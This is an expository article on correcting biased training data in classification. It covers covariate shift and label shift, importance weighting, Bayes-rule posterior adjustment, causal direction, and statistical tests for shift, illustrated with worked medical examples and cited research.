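# Covariate shift and label shift: correcting biased training data in classification

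## Biased training data and the two assumptions used to correct it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or patients' symptoms, into classes. It learns from labelled examples, which are inputs for which someone has already recorded the right class. Textbook methods assume that these examples come from the same population as the inputs the program will sort later, but often they do not. The examples may date from another season, or researchers may have recruited as many sick people as healthy ones because a random sample would have contained hardly any sick people. Any such mismatch is called dataset shift. Two special cases, covariate shift and label shift, matter in practice because each can be corrected without new labels.

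A medical classifier can overestimate or underestimate a disease if the disease's frequency in the training data differs from its frequency in the clinic. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker used as their motivating example a case-control study in which half the people in the training data have a disease. A model fitted to such data has a 50% starting probability of disease built into its outputs, however rare the disease is in the clinic. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagined the opposite error. A hospital trains a pneumonia detector in August on X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% have pneumonia, and in January the detector flags 5% of patients. The detector is the same, so the patients must have changed. The true rate may well exceed 5%, since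 a model fitted when pneumonia was rare tends to underestimate it in doubtful cases.

Let x be an input and y its class. The source data are labelled training examples drawn from a distribution p(x, y). The target data are the unlabelled inputs the classifier must work on, and q(x, y) is the joint distribution of these inputs and their unrecorded classes. We can therefore estimate all of p, but for q we can estimate only the input distribution q(x).

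Unlabelled data from the target is not enough. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a deliberately absurd example. Suppose the target's pictures of cats and dogs look exactly like the source's, but every label has flipped, so that what used to count as a cat now counts as a dog. The unlabelled pictures are the same as if nothing had happened, so no method that uses only them can tell the two situations apart. Any correction has to start from an assumption that ties q to p.

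### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Probability theory allows two ways of writing the same joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first line, p(x) describes how common each input is, and p(y|x), the posterior, is the probability of each class given the input. In the second, p(y) gives the class proportions in the population, and p(x|y) describes how common each input is within a class. The same two lines hold for q. Each of the two assumptions applies to one line, where the first factor can differ between p and q but the second is the same in both.

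Covariate shift means that q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). "Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. Amos Storkey gave the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but it does not change the lung cancer risk of a person with given habits.

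Label shift means that q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). In an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before.

The case-control study also produces label shift, provided the researchers chose people only by disease status. Researchers can violate this condition without noticing. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from the local hospital and its healthy controls from the whole US population. The patients are therefore also selected for seeking medical care and finding the right specialist, while the controls are not. As a result, the two groups differ in ways unrelated to cancer, and reweighting by class cannot correct this.

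Label shift generally changes p(y|x), as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) show in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. When a disease becomes more common, for example, a patient with a given symptom is more likely to have it. People often assume that p(y|x) stays the same because the definitions of the classes have not changed. The term conditional shift covers cases in which p(y|x) changes in a way that new class proportions alone do not explain, as in the extreme example of the flipped cats and dogs.

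The two assumptions can also hold together. González and colleagues describe two classes whose inputs lie in separate intervals, so the input determines the class. Changing the class proportions then changes q(x) but leaves every posterior at 0 or 1, which satisfies both definitions. They exclude this case by adding to the definition of covariate shift the requirement that p(x|y) change. In most real problems, the classes share some inputs, so the two assumptions can't both hold when the class proportions change.

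### Importance weighting

Let h be a classifier and ℓ(h(x), y) the loss from its prediction on one example, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The quantity that matters is the target risk, the average loss over the target population. Nobody can compute it directly, because the target examples have no labels. But multiplying and dividing by p(x, y) turns it into an average over the source:

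target risk = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(h(x), y)

The sums run over all pairs of input and class, and integrals replace them when x is continuous. The second line is the average source loss after multiplying each example's loss by the ratio in square brackets. This ratio still contains the unknown q(x, y), and here the assumptions do their work. Under covariate shift the posteriors cancel:

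q(x, y) / p(x, y) = q(x) q(y|x) / [p(x) p(y|x)] = q(x) / p(x)

Under label shift the within-class distributions cancel instead:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = q(y) q(x|y) / [p(y) p(x|y)] = q(y) / p(y)

The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the input weight, and q(y)/p(y) is the class weight. Importance weighting means attaching one of these weights to every source example and training on the weighted average loss. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) derives the method for covariate shift line by line and traces it to importance sampling, a 1951 technique for computing averages under one distribution using samples from another.

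When the source is a biased sample of the target population, the input weight can be written in terms of selection probabilities. Let s = 1 for people selected into the training data, and suppose that selection depends on x but, given x, not on y. Bayes' rule then gives p(x) = q(x) P(s=1|x) / P(s=1), so the input weight equals P(s=1) / P(s=1|x). A group with half the average chance of selection gets a weight of 2.

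The identity is exact for any fixed classifier if the weights are the true ones, but in practice they must be estimated. The input weight can be estimated from samples of both q(x) and p(x), although comparing two distributions of photographs is difficult. The class weight is only one number per class, but its numerator, q(y), depends on labels that nobody has observed, so it must be inferred from the inputs.

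### Adjusting the posteriors by Bayes' rule

Label shift permits a second correction that leaves the trained classifier alone and changes only its outputs. Saerens and colleagues derive it by writing Bayes' rule once for each population:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Under label shift the left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the target posterior gives

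q(y|x) = [p(x) / q(x)] · [q(y) / p(y)] · p(y|x)

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every class, so there is no need to know it. One multiplies each source posterior by its class weight and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σₖ w(k) p(k|x), with w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

With two classes, the rule simplifies to multiplying the source odds by the ratio of the two class weights to get the target odds. Saerens and colleagues already called the formula well known. In econometrics, *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models* (Imbens, 1992) uses it in the opposite direction, going from the population's posteriors to those of a deliberately skewed sample.

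The input to the formula must be the true source posterior or close to it. The model therefore has to be calibrated on the source, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 30% chance of illness, about 30% are ill. A model calibrated on the source is usually not calibrated on a target with different class proportions, and the adjustment is meant to correct this.

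Under covariate shift, the posteriors p(y|x) stay the same, so they need no adjustment. Imbens notes that when sampling depends only on x, the distribution of x drops out of the likelihood, so p(y|x) can be estimated as usual. Input weights help mainly when the model is misspecified, meaning that the model class does not contain the true relation between inputs and labels. Such a model must fit some regions badly, and the weights move its best fit to the regions where the target data lie.

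### One set of data, two answers

Lipton and colleagues point out that the two assumptions give different results when the only input is whether a patient coughs. Made-up numbers can illustrate the size of the difference. In the source, 10% of patients are ill. Coughing occurs in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so coughing patients make up 8% + 18% = 26% of the source. Of the patients who cough, 8/26, or 30.8%, are ill, compared with 2/74, or 2.7%, of those who do not. In the target, 50% of patients cough, and nobody knows who is ill.

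Under covariate shift, the posteriors stay the same, at 30.8% for patients who cough and 2.7% for those who don't. Half the patients now cough, so the share of ill patients is 0.5 × 30.8% + 0.5 × 2.7% = 16.7%. The input weights are 0.50/0.26 = 1.92 for a cough and 0.50/0.74 = 0.68 for no cough.

Under label shift, the symptom rates stay the same instead, so 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients cough in the target too. If π is the share of ill patients in the target, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) must equal 0.5, the share of target patients who cough, which makes π 50%. The class weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the ill and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the healthy, a ratio of 9. In the source, the odds of illness given a cough are 8 to 18. Multiplying them by 9 gives 4 to 1, or a posterior probability of 80%. For patients without a cough, the odds rise from 1 to 36 in the source to 1 to 4 in the target,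 or a posterior probability of 20%.

| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Ill, among those who cough | 30.8% | 30.8% | 80% |
| Ill, among those who do not cough | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Cough, among the ill | 80% | 91.9% | 80% |
| Cough, among the healthy | 20% | 41.6% | 20% |

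Both target columns are consistent with all the observed data, but the prevalence of the illness differs between them by a factor of three, and the more probable diagnosis for a coughing patient is "healthy" in one and "ill" in the other. Importance weighting leads to the same threefold difference in estimated error. A rule that classifies everyone as healthy is wrong on the 10% of the source who are ill, of whom ill people who cough make up 8% of the source and those who don't make up 2%. The rule's estimated target error is 8% × 1.92 + 2% × 0.68 = 16.7% with input weights and 10% × 5 = 50% with class weights.

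Other explanations are also possible. For example, a common cold might be going round, so that 46.7% of healthy patients now cough while the illness still affects 10% of all patients. The target would again contain 50% coughing patients, but only 16% of those coughing would be ill. This is a conditional shift, and neither correction accounts for it. More unlabelled patients would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the 50% more precise. Choosing between the explanations requires knowledge of how the data arose, or further inputs.

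### Overlap and effective sample size

Weighting cannot correct the source data if some kind of input occurs in the target but never in the source, because p(x) = 0 where q(x) > 0 and the input weight would have to be infinite. The overlap requirement excludes this case by requiring that whatever occurs in the target also occurs in the source with positive probability. This applies to inputs under covariate shift and to classes under label shift. Lipton and colleagues observe that for label shift it means having training examples of every class. That is much easier to check than overlap in inputs. It also ensures overlap in inputs, because label shift assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

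Conversely, classes that occur in the training data but not in the target do no harm. González and colleagues give the example of a digit recogniser trained on the digits 0 to 9 and applied to binary numbers. The digits 2 to 9 never occur in the target, so their class weight is zero and their examples have no effect.

Overlap may hold on paper and still be too thin to be useful. If an input is a thousand times rarer in the source than in the target, the few source examples that have it carry enormous weights, and the weighted average hangs on them. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

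effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th source example. Equal weights return the actual number of examples, and anything else returns less. Take 1,000 source patients from the cough example. With the input weights they are worth about 770. With the class weights they are worth 360, because the 100 ill patients now carry half of the total weight. The formula takes account of the weights alone, so it is a rough guide to the precision of any particular estimate, but a very low value is a good reason to distrust the corrected result.

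### Where the corrections came from, and their many names

Economists studied the problem before machine-learning researchers did. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, dealt with surveys that recruit people according to the choice under study, such as a transport survey that recruits bus passengers on the bus. They weighted each person by the chosen option's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. This is the class weight, although Imbens notes that they considered only population shares that are known exactly. The software package choicer still implements their method, as described in its documentation, *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*. In the same year Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, treated a harder case. Wages are recorded only for women who work, and unrecorded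 influences on a woman's wage may also affect whether she works. He modelled the selection alongside the wage and added a correction term to the regression. Because selection there can depend on the outcome even after accounting for x, his problem in general satisfies neither assumption. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced covariate shift under that name in 2000, together with weighting by q(x)/p(x). In 2002, Saerens and colleagues published a way to estimate unknown class proportions from the classifier's outputs on the target data. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, recalled that the method arose from classifying the pixels of remote-sensing images by land cover. Epidemiologists had estimated such proportions earlier, publishing in 1966 a forerunner of the estimator that Lipton and colleagues later developed. Lipton and colleagues learned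 of it only after submitting their paper.

Because these ideas developed in several fields, they have many names. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift, prior shift and class-prior change, and González and colleagues list several more. Drawing a sample by class is called choice-based or endogenous stratified sampling in econometrics and, as King and Zeng explain, a case-control design in epidemiology. Drawing a sample by input is called exogenous stratified sampling in econometrics and a cohort study in epidemiology. In machine learning, discarding examples of the common class to balance an imbalanced dataset creates label shift with known weights.

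Lipton and colleagues use "sample selection bias" as a synonym for covariate shift, whereas Storkey reserves it for selection that depends on the label and treats selection on inputs alone as ordinary covariate shift. Authors also disagree about "concept shift", the common name for conditional shift. Some use it for a change in what the labels stand for, others for any change in the relation between inputs and classes. Notation also varies. Dive into Deep Learning writes p for the target and q for the source, so a reader who copies a formula without checking the notation can invert every weight.

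## Deciding which assumption fits the data

In the cough example, two corrections fitted the same data, but their estimates of how many patients were ill differed threefold. The most reliable way to choose between them is to find out how the source examples got into the dataset. If the population changed, knowing whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features can help instead. Statistical tests are the least useful, because without target labels they can rule out label shift but never covariate shift.

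### Selection into the source data

Suppose the source is a biased sample of the target population. If a person's chance of selection depends only on x, selected people have the same class probabilities as everyone else with the same x, so covariate shift holds. The usual reason for such a bias, given in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020), is that examples with certain inputs are costly or difficult to collect. A screening study might recruit few people over 80 because they find the clinic hard to reach. Its data satisfy covariate shift if age is one of the classifier's inputs and the over-80s who come are as healthy as those who stay at home. The second condition is often false, because frail people are the most likely to stay at home.

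If selection depends only on the class, the selected members of each class are typical of that class, and the result is label shift. Case-control studies select this way. So does a birdsong collection with 500 recordings of each species. Its class proportions differ from those in any real wood, but the recordings of each species may still be typical of how it sounds there.

Selection on both the input and the class generally breaks both assumptions. For example, a disease registry might contain every ill person in a town, because laboratories must report positive tests, but only those healthy people who visited a clinic with a cough. Everyone in the registry without a cough is then ill, so p(y|x) differs from the town's, and every healthy person in it has a cough, so p(x|y) differs too. The shift still has some structure if the chance of selection is a factor for the input times a factor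 for the class. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies this kind of shift, which also arises when a label shift and a covariate shift occur one after the other.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) used causal graphs to study how selection affects the best possible predictor that also uses each person's subgroup. If selection depends only on the inputs, this predictor remains correct in the full population. If selection depends only on the class, its probabilities are miscalibrated in the full population, but a given score still corresponds to the same actual probability in every subgroup. If selection depends on both, scores are no longer guaranteed to be comparable across subgroups.

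Selection can also depend on an unrecorded variable. Suppose that 20% of smokers have a lung disease and 60% of smokers cough, compared with 2% and 10% of non-smokers, and that coughing and the disease are independent within each group. Smokers make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target, and the only input is the cough. The share of coughing patients who are ill is then 12.8% in the source and 18.2% in the target, so covariate shift fails. The share of ill patients who cough is 45.7% in the source and 56.9% in the target, so label shift fails too. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both x and y. In this example, recording smoking and adding it as an input makes p(y|x) the same in both populations, so covariate shift holds.

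Real selection rules can be hard to classify. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a skin cancer dataset with biopsy results as labels. Doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious under magnification, so the dataset does not represent skin lesions in general. If the doctors judged by the image alone and the classifier sees the same image, selection depends only on x and the posteriors are unaffected. But lesions that look harmless never get a biopsy, which violates overlap. If the doctors also considered how fast the lesion had grown, which the classifier doesn't know, selection depends on a hidden variable related to the class.

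A correction may be possible if doctors sometimes test harmless-looking cases too. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses covariate shift when only some cases are labelled. It multiplies the input weight by a second weight, 1/P(labelled|x), so that each labelled case also represents similar unlabelled cases. This second weight can correct only for labelling decisions that depend on x.

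### Causes and effects

Often the population changed between training and use without anyone selecting the data. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that the direction of cause and effect then indicates which part of the joint distribution to treat as fixed. Let C be a cause and E its effect. The distribution p(C) describes how often each value of the cause occurs, and p(E|C) describes the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect. They assume that the two are independent, meaning that neither contains information about the other, so a change in one is no reason to think the other changed too. In their example, the cell's machinery for splicing genetic transcripts may work the same way in two species whose genomes differ.

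Covariate shift fits when the inputs cause the label, because the mechanism is then p(y|x), which a change in the input distribution should leave unchanged. Label shift fits when the label causes the inputs, because the mechanism is then p(x|y), which a change in class proportions should leave unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues use the term anticausal for predicting a cause from its effects, and consider it very common. For example, a person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and a digit recogniser infers the intention from the image.

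The argument supports only a default expectation, because mechanisms do change, and it is weaker for label shift than for covariate shift. When x is the cause, a change in p(x) is a change in the cause, so the argument applies directly. When x is the effect, a change in p(x) could come from new class proportions or from a new mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore require deciding which of the two changed before correcting for the shift, and they offer only what they call rough ideas for how to decide. One idea assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus Gaussian noise.

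"On Causal and Anticausal Learning" gives indirect evidence that causal direction can guide the choice between the two assumptions. Its premise is that if x causes y, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so adding unlabelled inputs to the training data should not improve predictions. If y causes x, it might. To test this, 31 regression datasets from an earlier study were sorted by causal direction, using the researchers' own judgement, and the published errors with and without unlabelled inputs were compared. The unlabelled inputs reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets, where y causes x (p = 0.0156, the smallest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets). In the nine causal datasets there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). Results for classification pointed the same way, but only one of the eight datasets in one collection and three of the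 26 in the other were causal. More importantly, each comparison stayed within one population, so the results support the premise but don't test whether p(y|x) or p(x|y) stays the same in another population.

A dispute about ROC curves had led to the same division some years before. An ROC curve plots the share of positives that a classifier flags against the share of negatives that it flags, at every threshold. Under label shift neither share changes, so many researchers took the curve to be valid for any class proportions. Webb and Ting objected that a change in class proportions usually alters the two shares as well. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that this depends on the causal direction. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) cites their reply for the common practice of choosing either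 label shift or covariate shift as the model.

Webb and Ting's example was a golfer who plays when the weather is pleasant and she has no other commitments. Here the inputs cause the class. Suppose half of all days are pleasant and she is free on half of all days, independently of the weather. She plays on 25% of days, and a third of the days on which she doesn't play are pleasant. If the share of pleasant days rises to 80%, she plays on 40% of days, and two thirds of the remaining days are pleasant. The rule for playing is unchanged, so covariate shift holds. But p(x|y) has changed, and a classifier that predicts golf on every pleasant day now has twice the false positive rate.

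Fawcett and Flach answered with cases in which the class causes the inputs. One was an epidemic, in which label shift should hold unless the organism mutates. Another was a fluorescent tube factory, where an underheated element leaves an uneven coating. As the elements age, more tubes are defective, but a defective tube gives the same test readings as before.

The label shift assumption can fail even in an anticausal problem. In mobile phone fraud detection, legitimate customers include businesses and teenagers, who make different kinds of calls. If teenagers join faster than businesses, the distribution of legitimate calls changes even though no customer has changed habits. The same can happen with any class that contains subclasses. If only the viral form of pneumonia becomes more common in winter, then p(x|pneumonia) in January differs from p(x|pneumonia) in August.

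### When both assumptions hold

The choice makes no difference when both assumptions hold, as in an example from González and colleagues where no input occurs in both classes and only the class proportions change. The classes in the golf example don't share inputs either, because the inputs fully determine the golfer's decision. But label shift fails there because better weather changes the mixture of days on which nobody plays, as well as the class proportions.

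With two classes, if label shift holds and the class proportions change, covariate shift also holds if and only if the classes never share an input. The rule for adjusting posteriors multiplies the odds at every x by the ratio of the class weights, which is not 1 when the proportions change. Covariate shift requires the odds to stay the same, which is then possible only where they are zero or infinite. When the classes share no inputs, each input's weight q(x)/p(x) equals its class's weight q(y)/p(y), so the two corrections are the same.

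In some recognition tasks, the input almost determines the label. Nearly everyone agrees that a clearly written 7 is a 7, and it remains one however rare sevens become. The choice of assumption matters for ambiguous inputs, which are common in medicine.

### Two disputed cases: diagnosis and weather forecasting

Fawcett and Flach, like Lipton and colleagues, treat diagnosis as anticausal because diseases cause symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also adopts the label shift structure for diagnosis, and contrasts it with problems in which x causes y, where the label often records the time until an event such as death or relapse. But the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives predicting labels from medical images as an example of the causal direction.

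Castro and colleagues suggest resolving the disagreement by asking whether the label could have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would stay the same. It reflects the disease, which causes the lesion's appearance, so predicting it from the image is anticausal. A dermatologist's visual judgment of "benign" or "suspicious" might well change, so predicting that judgment is causal. Labels from radiology reports are harder to categorize, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image. Two datasets of chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" can therefore call for different assumptions, depending on where the labels came from.

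The inputs can also include both causes and effects of the label, as when a patient's record lists both exposure to an infected person and fever. According to *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018), covariate shift can hold for such a record if the difference between the populations does not act directly on the effects. For example, an outbreak may cause more people to meet an infected person while nothing else changes. If the record includes exposure, p(y|x) stays the same, and this is covariate shift. If the record contains only symptoms, and exposure affects these only through the illness, the same outbreak is label shift. The right assumption therefore depends on which variables the classifier is given, as well as on the biology.

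In weather forecasting, the state of the atmosphere causes both today's barometer reading (x) and tomorrow's rain (y). The reading comes before the rain but doesn't cause it, since pushing the needle down by hand would not make it rain. Schölkopf and colleagues group such confounded cases with the anticausal ones, because p(y|x) may depend on p(x) in both. This grouping doesn't justify assuming label shift, though. Between winter and summer, both the chance of rain at a given pressure and the pressures that typically precede rain may change. Covariate shift becomes more plausible as the inputs come to include temperature, humidity and wind. With a nearly complete description of the atmosphere as input, p(y|x) depends mostly on physics, which is the same in every season.

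### What unlabelled target data can refute

Unlabelled target inputs that satisfy overlap cannot contradict covariate shift, because drawing a label for each one from the source posterior p(y|x) gives a possible target population that satisfies covariate shift. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) similarly notes that most of its own assumptions are untestable without labelled target data, and concludes that background knowledge about plausible shifts is critical.

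Label shift is more restrictive. It requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the source's class distributions:

q(x) = Σₖ q(y=k) p(x|y=k)

Under label shift, the class proportions can change between the training and target data, but the distribution of features within each class can't. Suppose a feature occurs in 10% of one class and 30% of the other. Between 10% and 30% of the target population must then have the feature. If 60% of a large target sample has it, the label shift assumption is false, and solving for the class proportions would give the second class a share of 250%.

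The cough example can't be decided this way. Coughing occurs in 20% of healthy and 80% of ill patients, so label shift is compatible with any overall rate from 20% to 80%, including the observed 50%. With one unknown proportion and one observed frequency, a proportion that fits can nearly always be found. This changes when the input can take more values than there are classes, because k classes have k − 1 unknown proportions, while an input with m possible values supplies m − 1 observed frequencies.

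Suppose the hospital also records fever, which occurs in 60% of ill and 10% of healthy patients, and therefore in 15% of the source. If half of the target patients are ill, as label shift implies given the cough rate, 35% of them should have a fever. If the extra coughing instead comes from a common cold that causes no fever, the fever rate stays at 15%. Solving for the share of ill patients then gives 50% from the cough rate but 10% from the fever rate, which refutes label shift. A fever rate of 35% would support label shift, because a different rate could have refuted it.

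This result would not count against covariate shift, though, because covariate shift is consistent with any result. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give an example with a continuous input in which both assumptions again fit the data but imply different error rates. They also prove more generally that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target can be determined only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumption about the shift together leave a single possible q(y|x).

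### Tests without target labels

The simplest test checks for any shift at all. Lipton and colleagues run a fixed classifier on held-out source inputs and on target inputs, then test whether the two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. Under label shift, the classifier's predictions within each true class have the same distribution in the source and target data. If its confusion matrix is also invertible, the overall distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the class proportions change. The test compares single numbers instead of images, which have hundreds of dimensions or more.

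Lipton and colleagues tried their test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20,000 images each for training, validation and testing. To create a shift, they removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation images. With no fives removed, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. With half removed, it detected the shift more often than a leading test that compares the images themselves, and it improved as the classifier received more training. They suggest correcting a classifier only after such a test finds a shift, because a correction can harm the classifier when there is no shift.

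A positive result does not identify the type of shift. In the cough example, covariate shift, label shift and the common cold would all produce one. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains how the interpretation depends on the assumption. If p(x|y) is fixed, any change in the inputs must come from the class proportions. If p(x) is fixed, any departure from the original joint distribution must come from p(y|x). A negative result is also inconclusive, since the inputs can change without affecting the predictions.

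To test label shift itself, Lipton and colleagues propose a further check in an appendix. One estimates the class weights, for instance from the confusion matrix, weights the source examples by class, and compares the weighted source inputs with the target inputs. Let φ(x) be a list of features of x, ŵ the estimated class weight, and n and m the numbers of source and target examples. The check computes

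‖ (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(yᵢ) φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

where the xᵢ are source inputs and the x′ⱼ are target inputs. If label shift is true or nearly so, this distance should be about as large as the sampling error in the two averages and in ŵ. A much larger distance is evidence against label shift.

Comparing the weighted source features with the target features tests the label shift assumption only if the features contain information that was not used to estimate the weights. In the cough example, weighting ill patients by 5 and healthy ones by 0.56 brings the source's cough rate to exactly 50%, but the weights were calculated to produce that rate, so the match is not evidence of label shift. If the features also include fever, the weighted source has a fever rate of 35%, and a target rate of 15% would show that the assumption is wrong. An analogous check cannot test the covariate shift assumption,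 because the correct input weights make the source inputs match the target inputs whether or not the posteriors have changed. It can only reveal badly estimated weights.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, built the same idea into a procedure for monitoring medical classifiers:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs on reference and target images. Separately, compare features of the images from a second neural network that learned from images without labels. If neither comparison finds a difference, stop.
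2. Estimate the target's class proportions, and resample the reference images by class to match them.
3. Compare the image features again. If the difference has gone, report a change in prevalence.
4. If the difference remains, report covariate shift. If the classifier's outputs also differed before the resampling and no longer do, report a change in prevalence as well.

The two comparisons in the first step, of the classifier's outputs and of image features, complement each other. Comparing outputs detected changes in prevalence best but missed over 95% of changes in the ratio of men to women among chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, it detected only a quarter of changes in scanner, while comparing image features from any trained network detected at least 80%.

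Roschewitz and colleagues tested the whole procedure on shifts they created by resampling public datasets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, 200 times for each setting. It correctly identified changes in prevalence in 85% of cases on average with 500 target images, and in 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified changes in scanner or image source in 89% of cases on average with 500 images, or 250 exams for mammography. When prevalence and image characteristics changed together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images, and 75% of the time for the hardest combination.

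The procedure does well at testing whether new class proportions explain the change in the images, but that is not enough to choose a correction. If they do not explain it, label shift is false, but covariate shift may be false too, because the procedure does not check whether p(y|x) has stayed the same. A new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy would be reported as covariate shift even though it changes the probability of disease given a cloudy image. (The paper's formal definition of prevalence shift mistakenly holds p(y|x) fixed, whereas resampling by class assumes a fixed p(x|y).) The simulated changes in prevalence also satisfied label shift by design, because the researchers drew images at random within each class. Real outbreaks may not satisfy it. In one of the chest X-ray datasets, radiologists assigned the labels by looking at the images, and in another, the labels came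 from radiology reports. Castro and colleagues consider these kinds of labels causal or hard to place.

A detected shift may also be harmless. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared monitoring methods on 14 datasets. On seven of these, the classifier's accuracy rose or fell by less than 4.8 percentage points. A standard test for differences between inputs raised an alarm almost every time on five of those seven. Their own monitor raised fewer false alarms overall, but it also raised an alarm almost every time on two of the seven. They exclude pure label shift and conditional shift from its scope.

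### Tests with target labels

A change in p(y|x) alone does not change the distribution of the inputs, as the example of the flipped cats and dogs showed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) therefore describes an unrestricted joint shift as unidentifiable without target labels. With some target labels, each part of the distribution can be tested for shift. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) developed DetectShift to do this in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*.

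It measures every change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the target of log(q/p), which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The total divergence splits in two ways, matching the two ways of writing the joint distribution:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

Covariate shift means that KL(y|x) is zero, and label shift means that KL(x|y) is zero. For the cough example, the values with natural logarithms are:

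| Divergence of target from source | If covariate shift holds | If label shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and classes together | 0.131 | 0.511 |
| Inputs | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Classes given the input | 0 | 0.380 |
| Classes | 0.021 | 0.511 |
| Inputs given the class | 0.110 | 0 |

Unlabelled data can supply only the second row, which is the same in both columns.

To estimate the divergences, DetectShift pools the labelled source and target examples and trains a classifier to tell which population an example came from. The classifier's odds, corrected for the two sample sizes, estimate q/p. Doing this with x and y together, with x alone and with y alone gives three divergences, and subtracting each of the last two from the first gives the two conditional ones. The method then simulates what each estimate would look like if nothing had changed. For p(x|y), it shuffles the source and target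 tags among examples of the same class. For p(y|x), it replaces the target labels with random draws from an estimate of p(y|x), so the false alarm rate for p(y|x) is only approximately right and depends on how good that estimate is.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested DetectShift on two image datasets and a set of product reviews, with 30,000 examples in each. They created label shift by dividing the classes unequally between source and target. DetectShift correctly found changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) and none in p(x|y), except when the shift was very small. The alternative tests missed the change in p(y|x). In another experiment, the source was MNIST and the target contained a growing share of digits from a second collection, USPS. DetectShift found changes in p(x) and p(x|y) but no clear change in p(y|x), which suggests covariate shift, and weighting by inputs improved the predictions.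 But each comparison used only about 310 images for testing, so the method may have missed a real change.

The method also applies where neither assumption holds. In credit records from Brazil, with 20,000 people sampled per month, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) became a larger share of the total shift starting in February 2020, around the start of the pandemic. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that relief for borrowers, such as longer payment periods, caused this. The chance that a person with a given record would pay late had changed, and weighting training examples by their inputs cannot correct for that.

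Noisy labels make such changes harder to measure. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) simulated numerical labels whose average for a given input was 1.0 higher in the target, with 10,000 labelled examples from each population. The estimated shift stayed close to 1.0 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, but the shift became hard to identify once the standard deviation was far above 1.0.

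### How many labels the choice needs

Telling two specific explanations apart can take far fewer labels than these methods use. In the cough example, 16.7% of target patients are ill under covariate shift and 50% under label shift. If doctors examine 40 patients chosen at random from the target, they should find about 7 ill patients in the first case and about 20 in the second. Suppose they choose label shift if at least 13 are ill, and covariate shift otherwise. By the binomial distribution, this rule is wrong 1.1% of the time under covariate shift and 0.8% of the time under label shift.

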